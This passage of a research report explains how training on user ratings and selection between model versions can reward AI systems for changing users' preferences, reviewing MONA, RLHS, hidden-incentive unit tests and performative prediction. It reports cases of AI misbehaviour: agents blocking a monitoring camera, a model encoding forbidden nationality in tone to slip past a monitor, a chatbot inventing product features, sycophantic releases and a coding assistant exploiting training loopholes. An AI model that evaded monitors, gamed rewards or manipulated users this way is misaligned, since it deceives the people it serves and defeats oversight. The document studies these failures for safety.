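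A delayed rating can also lead a recommender with a short horizon to optimize for the long term. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose whichever item has the highest predicted value on a long-term measure, such as the total time a user watches in a session, which YouTube used in 2016. Each choice looks myopic, but the total also depends on what the recommender shows later. A company that repeatedly deploys the recommender, records the totals and retrains on them is in effect carrying out policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best far-sighted policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender reaches the same policy that full reinforcement learning would have found. Carroll and colleagues add that real predictions are imperfect and real audiences keep changing, and nobody has measured how much this weakens the effect.

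For example, suppose training credits each of the weekly assistant's choices with the total score over three weeks, and the assistant starts by giving everyone plain help. If it tries a week of cultivation on a critical user and then returns to plain help, the total is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15, less than the 18 from plain help throughout. With the few users who are already won over, the same trial scores 9 + 6 + 6 = 21, so the retrained assistant starts cultivating them. In the next round, a week of cultivation wins over a critical user, and the assistant then keeps cultivating that user, for a total of 3 + 9 + 9 = 21. After one more retraining, the assistant therefore cultivates everyone.

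### Three effects of a longer horizon

Some researchers had recommended keeping horizons short to avoid incentives to influence users, while others had described influence that increases reward within one step, or that stops being advantageous as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by identifying three separate effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a difficult idea may take many steps, and so may changing what they want. If an influence takes at least N steps, a system can't carry it out in training that considers fewer than N. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some kinds of influence, but not those that take only one step.

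A longer horizon also gives the system more time to recover the reward it gives up to influence the user. For example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist takes one step, but under real-time reward the system benefits only from the third step on.

The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can include harm that comes too late for a shorter one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with their clickbait example. Suppose, with invented scores, that a trusting reader gives clickbait an 8 and ordinary news a 6, while a reader disillusioned by clickbait gives news only a 3. A recommender with a one-day horizon serves clickbait. Over two days, however, clickbait followed by news scores 8 + 3 = 11, less than the 12 from two days of news.

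But the best two-day plan is news followed by clickbait, which earns 6 + 8 = 14. A recommender trained on episodes of a fixed length has an incentive to serve clickbait on the last day of each episode, because the harm comes after the episode ends. A recommender that makes a new two-day plan every morning always schedules clickbait for the next day, so it never serves any. Carroll and colleagues show that in their version of the example, replanning with any horizon longer than one step removes clickbait. They report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the attempt succeeded.

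The myopic recommender gains nothing from its readers' disillusionment, which is a side effect of getting the first click. Clickbait therefore shows that myopic systems can harm their users, but it isn't user tampering in the strict sense. The longer horizon discourages clickbait only because disillusioned readers give lower scores. If clickbait instead made readers want more of it, a longer horizon would strengthen the incentive to show it.

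The three effects can all apply to one kind of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. With two to five steps it can, but doing so earns less than leaving them alone. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and from 16 steps onwards it is worse again. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is best for every odd horizon but no even one.

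They don't expect real systems to alternate like that. A more practical difficulty is that a deployed system can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might give its recommender enough time to build addictive habits in users.

### When a long horizon guarantees the incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. Their theorem covers a decision process with finitely many states and actions, no randomness in how things change, and a person with two possible cognitive states. The person starts in θ₀. The system can reach a situation where a particular action moves them to θ₁, and nothing can move them back.

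Let r̄(π; s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step if the system follows policy π forever, starting from world state s with the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the world state at the start and s₁ the one immediately after the influence. The theorem requires some policy π and some positive number ε such that

r̄(π; s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀; s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. In words, the changed person must give higher scores in the long run than the system could ever earn from the unchanged one. If so, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximize real-time reward influence the person.

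A policy can go straight to the situation where influence is possible, influence the person, and then follow π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so whatever reward the policy earns during them, their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This policy's long-run average, like π's, therefore exceeds that of any policy without influence by more than ε. For large enough h, its total reward after h steps is ahead by more than εh points. Because the process is finite, the proof only needs to compare it with finitely many policies, so a single horizon is long enough for it to beat them all.

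The weekly example satisfies these conditions. The won-over user gives 9 points a week in the long run and the critical user at most 6. After H weeks, cultivation leads by 3(H − 1) − 3 points, which is positive when H is greater than 2.

Permanence is a strong condition, since most changes in people wear off or can be undone. But the conclusion doesn't require it, because influencing Bob yields more reward over a long enough run even though his change can be undone.

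The more important limit is that a "sufficiently long" horizon may be longer than any used in training. If winning the user over loses 3 points and gains only 0.01 points a week, it raises the total only after more than 301 weeks, and no developer trains an assistant over six years of one person's life. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. It gives a reason to expect trouble from real-time ratings as horizons grow, but it doesn't show that the horizon is long enough for any particular assistant.

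### One step at a time, with an overseer's forecast

A fully myopic assistant has no incentive to do groundwork that helps only later, such as writing good tests before writing a program. MONA, a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, keeps the short horizon but adds to the immediate reward an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be. The system can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful when the system takes it.

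Combining a short horizon with approval-based reward matters because each is weak alone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that a short-sighted system can still stumble on a trick that earns reward immediately, and a far-sighted one can spend many steps influencing whoever gives the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, followed by bad programs that passed them. The MONA-trained model's programs passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of good tests.

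In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and it made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without that knowledge, and changing the stated nationality had little effect on its decisions.

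The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

A further experiment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents had an incentive to do this, since they earned more when they tried it, but they never settled on it, so there was no bad behaviour for MONA to prevent.

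None of these environments includes a person whose tastes can change. The test-writing environment is the closest to user tampering, because the model's first action sets the standard for judging its second. MONA removes the model's incentive to lower that standard, and by the same logic it would remove an assistant's incentive to make a user more lenient in later ratings.

Whether MONA removes the incentive in the weekly example depends on the overseer. If the overseer doesn't realize that cultivation will raise later scores, or realizes it and objects, cultivation gets no credit for them and scores 3 against plain help's 6. But if the overseer foresees the higher scores and mistakes them for a benefit, the forecast over three weeks adds 18 points to cultivation and 12 to plain help, so cultivation wins 21 to 18. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the true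 future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is also best for ordinary reinforcement learning.

They describe a similar failure in which an overseer relies on a prediction market to value each step of the loan task. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

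Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn approval. They advise developers to choose steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. To prevent user tampering, each step would also have to be too short to change the user much. A single reply may often be short enough, but a month of companionship treated as one step would not be, even though the horizon is one step in both cases.

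A myopic assistant can still exploit a change that it had no reason to cause. If a user becomes attached to the assistant by accident, cultivation earns a rating of 9 the following week and plain help earns a 6, so training with a one-week horizon favours cultivating that user from then on. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a myopic agent may set up a longer trick by accident and then exploit it. They think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such tricks.

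### Approval that depends on outcomes

Letting the overseer see what happens next, to improve its forecasts, can bring back the bad behaviour even when the horizon is one step. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. Instead of asking a model to rate each summary, they passed the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone.

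They rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, though they expect overseers will often do better by predicting how useful the action will be if the AI system carries on, without watching it do so. Simulating the outcome is riskier. The riskiest is to wait for the real outcome and reward the action accordingly, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* starts from this range and studies approval that a model has learned to give.

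A rating that a user gives a month later is among the least safe, because by then the user has seen the real outcome, which the assistant's later actions helped to produce.

MONA trades some performance for safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover good strategies that no overseer understands, and a MONA-trained system will usually miss them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until they saw how well it worked. A MONA-trained system can still outperform its overseers. If approval for each action reflects how well an expert would do after it, the resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the expert. When they published MONA in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time, which they thought posed too little risk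 to justify the lost performance.

A developer can also compromise by having the agent count the rewards of the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, a somewhat longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but too long a horizon made the agent block the camera again. This compromise is unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem where an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two earns −91.

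### Ratings given after simulated consequences

A user who rates advice a month later, rather than immediately, knows how things turned out but may also have come to judge differently. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to provide most of that knowledge without the change in judgment. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do after the conversation and what would follow. An evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

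They start from the observation that someone rating advice immediately has to guess its consequences, and the advice itself can influence the guess. If U is the user's utility, an immediate rating reflects

E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

and a hindsight rating reflects

E[U], given what the simulator predicts about the world

The assistant can raise the first quantity by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise the second this way if the simulator predicts events in the world without reading the conversation. The simulator may be wrong, but the assistant's words don't affect its errors, so training gives the assistant no incentive to make them worse.

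Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the user's true utility. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and the rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the remaining error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 with fifty steps. The proof assumes the user's preferences stay fixed, so it covers an assistant that misleads people about what will happen but not one that changes what they value.

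In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customers couldn't. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and less if the customer paid more than necessary. Liang and colleagues trained two small open language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as both judge and simulator. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

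| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to make up product features. In one case it falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three sets had that resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction considerably, but the lost satisfaction seems to have come largely from false claims. The small model's cruder simulations worked nearly as well as the large model's, which supports the idea that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful.

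Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. On a five-point scale, participants' immediate ratings averaged 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average was 2.65 for the first and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the first and 23 percent for the second. Because the immediate ratings were nearly equal, a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

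This is good evidence that hindsight helps against false beliefs. It provides little evidence about changed values, because the researchers told each participant what to look for. Even if the chatbot had persuaded someone that 8K resolution didn't matter, the measure of true utility would have stayed the same.

### Hindsight when the user's values can change

Whether hindsight simulation protects the user depends on who gives the rating. Suppose the weekly user, while still critical, watches a realistic simulation of four weeks of cultivation, including their own growing attachment to the assistant. By their present standards, they would give it 12 points, against 24 for plain help. The simulation would then protect them, because it shows the consequences to someone who hasn't lived through them. If the developer instead asks the simulated user at the end of the month, cultivation gets 36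 points and scores higher than plain help. This second arrangement is final reward with a simulator added.

The first arrangement has the same weakness as initial reward. A reluctant piano beginner who watches a simulation of their future self happily practising scales may be impressed, or may find it absurd and ask for their favourite tunes instead.

Simulating a change in the user also weakens the argument that the assistant can't exploit the simulator's errors. The simulator can predict whether a television has 8K resolution without using the conversation, because nothing the assistant says affects the resolution. But how attached a user will be in a month depends heavily on what the assistant says, so the simulator would have to use the conversation to predict it. Training could then reward conversations for which the simulator wrongly predicts a good outcome. Liang and colleagues recognize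 that long, many-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations than theirs.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback more generally. They accept that *RLHS* is aimed at sycophancy, which MONA can't fix. But they argue that rewarding actions for their outcomes encourages the multi-step tricks that MONA prevents, as the frozen decision-maker showed. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would rather use forecasts and find other ways to help overseers see through a persuasive reply.

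The two sets of experiments are compatible, because they differ in whether the system could corrupt the outcome. In the shopping task, the product either met the requirement or didn't, and seeing the result exposed the lie. In the loan task, the system could influence the result through its tone, and because the result was treated as approval, the system was rewarded for influencing it. Rating a coding assistant after a month may resemble the shopping task if the user can check whether the program still works. With a companion chatbot, much of the outcome is the user's state of mind, so waiting a month gives the chatbot more time to shape what the user will report.

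## How selection between models can reward changing the users

A developer can train every version of an assistant to maximize reward for only its next reply, then release the version that users rate highest over a month. Each version has that month to change the people who judge it, so the selection rewards winning users over even though the training does not. Researchers call a slower process like this, which optimizes over the results of ordinary training, an outer loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in small experiments that adding an outer loop can make a short-sighted learner act as if it were far-sighted.

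### Changing who the users are and changing what they want

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. If a crash predictor is trained on summer roads and then used in snow, its data shift, but this isn't ADS because the predictor doesn't affect the weather. If a collision alarm makes drivers brake, crashes become rarer in its data. This shift is ADS, and it is intended, since the alarm is meant to prevent crashes.

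ADS takes two forms. Covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of users, where x describes a user. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Concept shift changes P(y | x), where y is what a given kind of user chooses. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which people judged a fake news story more accurate if they had already seen it, and presume that such readers also become more interested in similar stories.

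Only concept shift can be user tampering in the strict sense, since covariate shift needn't change anyone's mind. But both can have the same effect on an average rating. Suppose five users rate an assistant 9 and five rate it 5, for an average of 7. The average rises to 9 if the assistant leads the five critics to rate it 9 too (concept shift), or if it drives them away (covariate shift).

### Hidden incentives

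Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, including later performance that the training objective ignores. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*, and the learner behaves as though it didn't exist.

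A learner may still change users by accident when the incentive to change them is hidden from it, and it has no reason to keep their preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they don't want a system to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

Developers often hide incentives from a learner unintentionally, for instance by training it on stored data that its present choices can't affect. A change to the training procedure can then reveal the incentive, even if the objective stays the same. It is hard to check whether a training procedure reveals an incentive in a large system, because the learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive if the task is too difficult or the training too short. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

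### Two unit tests

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. The numbers come from normal distributions:

y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

where s is 0 or 1. The best guess for each is 0. But if the learner's guess for y₂ is above 0.5, s becomes 0 at the next step, and y₁ is then certain to be 0. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and can save σ² at the next step. Ordinary gradient training considers only the current error, which pulls the guess for y₂ back towards 0. A learner fails the test if its guess for y₂ stays above 0.5, because it is then making its future task easier instead of predicting well.

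The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, a single agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

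Defecting earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with a discount factor of zero, so it should learn to defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it accepts a lower reward now to improve later conditions. The invented weekly assistant does the same when it cultivates a critical user.

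### How population-based training reveals the incentive

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The copies keep everything the originals learned, so this outer loop can directly select learned behaviour that produces ADS.

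The learners almost always passed both tests without this outer loop but often failed with it, particularly when the population was large and T was small. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that behave far-sightedly by chance, and a small T gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy them.

A short calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows why copying has this effect. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability q and has done so for at least two steps. Its expected reward at the latest step is

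q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

The q term is the expected benefit of having cooperated last time, and the q/2 term is the expected cost of cooperating now. Expected reward rises with q, so the outer loop selects for agents that cooperate more. The inner loop lowers q because it treats the previous action as fixed, which leaves only the cost of cooperating now. Each learner can therefore be perfectly myopic while the population moves towards cooperation.

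This works even if T is 1 and the outer loop uses only a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. After another step, both defectors have used up the benefit of their earlier cooperation and earn −1/2, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then replaces both defectors with copies of the cooperators.

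Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations for the failures. One is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer time than the inner loop, and the other is that it picks up the correlation between an agent's present policy and the state its earlier actions produced. To test the longer timescale alone, they replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and had it maximize the total reward of the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was more than 1. So a longer timescale is enough to reveal the incentive, even without copying successful learners.

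### Cooperation without an outer loop

To test correlation alone, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. The agent kept an average of the rewards it had received for each action. It took the action with the higher average 90 percent of the time and otherwise acted at random. In three of the five runs they show in detail, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

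If the agent were equally likely to have just cooperated or just defected, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent in a cooperative phase has usually just cooperated, so most of its cooperative actions earn 0. When a few defections earn 1/2 and raise the average for defecting, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. Only the first defection in the series earns 1/2, and the rest earn −1/2, so the average for defecting soon falls and the agent returns to cooperating. In the failed runs, both averages hovered around −0.07.

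This failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of a bad defection and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Some failures persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour if the learner's averages mix up the effect of an action with the effect of the situation in which it usually takes that action.

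### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner visits the same copy twice before the next selection. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If that learner's predecessor cooperates with probability q′, its expected reward is

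q′ − q/2 − 1/2

Its own cooperation now only lowers its score relative to the others, so the outer loop has no reason to favour it.

With context swapping, the results of both unit tests returned to nearly those of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs.

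### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to test whether selection has the same effect in a setting closer to real recommenders. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click and puts one at the top of the page. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, so the mix of readers changes (covariate shift). Their interest in that kind of article always rises, so what they tend to click also changes (concept shift).

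The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training. The outer loop of that training selected for accuracy every 10 steps. This made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. The readers were typically all of one type after a few hundred steps.

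A more accurate recommender may shift its readers more just because it shows them what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Selection increased the shift only above 60 percent accuracy, and at low accuracy the selected recommenders shifted readers less than the others. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

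The simulation's rules make readers like whatever they see, so some shift was expected, but selection for accuracy added to it. This result also depends on the rules. It held when the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. Other researchers have since rerun the simulation to test a different remedy.

Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and with one it made no clear difference to the rate or extent of the shift. The 20 copies of the site start with the same readers but diverge over time, so a recommender moved to a new copy may need to behave quite differently. Assistants' users differ from the start, so simply rotating models among them may not work well either.

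### Learning about people and steering them

The unit tests show that an outer loop can find a policy that ordinary training would miss. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, describes more exactly where each process ends up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

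Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on an example z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces. In symbols, θ_S is stable if

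θ_S minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)

The search for a stable model takes people as they are under the present model, while the search for an optimal model also accounts for how they would change under a different one.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, which they describe as a biased coin, can stand for a recommender. Half of a site's readers lean towards political articles (x = 1) and half lean away (x = −1). The model predicts a click with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is

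1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the readers' original leaning and ε is the strength of the model's influence on them. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table takes μ and ε to be 0.2 and shows the readers who lean towards politics.

| Model | θ | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on readers it has not influenced | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
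| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, predicting 83 percent when the result is 77 percent. It still has the lowest average error because its exaggeration makes readers more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Russell's argument about click-maximizing algorithms has the same form.

If the site keeps retraining on its latest readers, θ goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 and approaches 0.25, the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Otherwise it can fail to converge. Retraining alone still changes the readers, whose clicks rise from 70 to 75 percent, but it doesn't search for a model that would change them more.

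Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, describe the gap between the two models as the difference between learning and steering. If R(φ, θ) is the loss of model θ on people shaped by an earlier model φ, then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

A company that trains on past data can reduce only the learning term, R(φ, θ). The bracketed term is the gain or loss from changing people. When the site in the example moves from the stable model to the optimal one, the learning term gets worse by about 0.007, but the site gains about 0.011 from changing people.

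Hardt and colleagues point out that a company can optimize the whole expression by modelling people's reactions or by running A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. With an A/B test, the company doesn't need a theory of how people change, as long as the test runs long enough for them to change. Although the example is about accuracy, they note that the same distinction applies to other objectives, which would include ratings or return visits.

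They also prove that the company's ability to change people's behaviour, which they call its performative power, limits how much it can gain from steering. In their economic model, this power is greatest for a monopoly that can personalize its decisions, and competition reduces it. An assistant that remembers its users and writes each reply for them can personalize a great deal, although a dissatisfied user can often switch to a rival.

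### What selects between versions of an assistant

The clearest published example of an outer loop for chatbots comes from Meta. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve only their social chatbot's next message, treating the conversation so far as fixed. They then tested versions on randomly chosen users for seven days, measuring breadth (how many days people used the chatbot) and depth (how much those who used it did so). Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch beat their baseline on these measures, with the largest gains being 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The tests also helped determine how later versions learned, because the team switched to a new reinforcement learning algorithm after it produced more engagement.

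The inner loop here has a horizon of one reply and the outer loop has a horizon of a week, much as in the unit tests. Nie and colleagues measured a rise in engagement. Some of that rise may have come from changes in the users, but a chatbot that suits people as they are would get the same result. Their measure of depth could also rise without anyone using the chatbot more. If half the users send ten messages a week and half send two, the average is six. If half of the light users then leave, the average among those who remain is over seven. The measure of breadth would fall, so reporting both gives some protection against mistaking a change in who the users are for an improvement.

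OpenAI has also selected versions of ChatGPT partly by whether people come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company's engineers made many candidates for an April 2025 update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred one candidate's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI released that version, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent than about whether users accomplish what they came for, but also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal to increase daily users by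 5 percent by the end of the year.

A user's decision to return is also a later judgment of the assistant. People may return because the assistant is useful or because they have become attached to it, and the return rate counts both. Choosing versions by return rate would therefore probably favour one that creates attachment, if one were among the candidates. None of these reports measures whether the chosen version changed what its users wanted.

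Selection among releases is also much weaker than population-based training. In the unit tests, failures were most common with large populations and frequent selection, whereas OpenAI tested a handful of candidates and Meta deployed eight versions in about nine months. So little selection is unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy for changing users, but it could still favour a simple trait, such as warmth, if the candidates already differ in it and it makes people come back.

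Retraining on users' reactions can be much faster. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of the coding assistant Composer every five hours, trained on reactions to the one before. In A/B tests, programmers kept 2.28 percent more of its edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. It issued broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the system discarded examples with broken commands, and it asked questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, since they want to get things done and their complaints expose such tricks. Complaints should expose tricks that annoy people, but they wouldn't expose an assistant that had made its users less careful, because programmers who stop checking edits also keep more of them and complain less.

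Higher ratings after retraining don't show that users have changed either. Han and colleagues tested their assistant on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version with a moderate reward for hearts received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a strong reward received 28 percent more. The most visible difference was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, though the version with the strong reward also showed reward hacking. The whole increase could have come from people who had always liked a cheerful tone.

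*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what could happen over many rounds if users do change. In its mathematical model, users choose among several outputs, the developer retrains on the chosen ones, and users' tastes then move towards what the new model produces. Even if tastes stay fixed, a slight preference for one kind of output makes it more common each round. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are flattering, users see two random replies at a time, and they pick the flattering one in 60 percent of mixed pairs. Flattering replies then make up 55 percent of the next model's training data and about 60 percent of the training data for the model after that.

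If users' tastes also change, the outcome can depend on where the process starts. Wei and colleagues prove that if an output starts out common enough and close enough to users' tastes, it eventually replaces all the others, and users come to prefer it. They call this "winner lock-in". Adding a large enough share of fixed reference data at every round prevents lock-in, and the process then reaches the same result from any starting point. No step in this process selects a model for its ability to change users, so the change in tastes is a side effect of retraining. Wei and colleagues assume that tastes move towards the model's output, and how far this happens with a real assistant has to be measured.

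Users can also influence the choice of models outside tests. Fortune (2026) reports that devoted users once saved GPT-4o from retirement, and that they protested again when OpenAI scheduled its retirement for February 2026. About 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. If the model created some of that devotion, it helped produce the people who campaigned to keep it. But it may simply have attracted people who wanted such a companion, and in 2026 OpenAI was determined to retire it despite the protests.

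### Measuring the change in users

When an A/B test keeps the same people in each group, its results reflect both a version's appeal and how that version changes them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated the two effects for search advertising. One method is to give both groups the same version after the test ends. Any remaining difference must come from the versions they saw earlier.

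Another method gives results while the test is still running. One group sees the new version for months. A second group also sees it, but Google draws new members every day from a large pool of people who almost always see the old version. On any given day, both groups see the same thing and differ only in what they saw before. The comparison also cancels out seasonal and other outside changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds such outside changes to the theory, alongside the changes a model causes.

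Hohnhold and colleagues used this method on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. People's willingness to click on ads gradually moved to a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Google then built the predicted long-term effects into its criterion for choosing between versions, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. This is a documented case of a company deliberately using an outer loop to select for an effect on users' later behaviour. By Google's account, showing fewer ads improved both the user experience and the business, so the incentive to change users worked in their favour here.

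The method would work the same way for the invented weekly assistant. The table gives four-week totals for groups that start with critical users.

| Who gives the scores | Plain help | Cultivation |
|---|---|---|
| The same users every week | 24 | 30 |
| New users each week, who have so far had only plain help | 24 | 12 |

Cultivation wins when the users stay the same throughout. If new users are drawn each week, it gets a 3 every time, and the difference of 18 points is the value of having changed the users. Drawing new users is also a practical form of context swapping, and it avoids the problem in the news simulation because all the users come from the same pool. A developer who selected versions by their scores in the second row would remove the outer loop's reward for winning users over, but the same rule would reject the piano teacher.

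## Penalizing the preference shifts a system would cause

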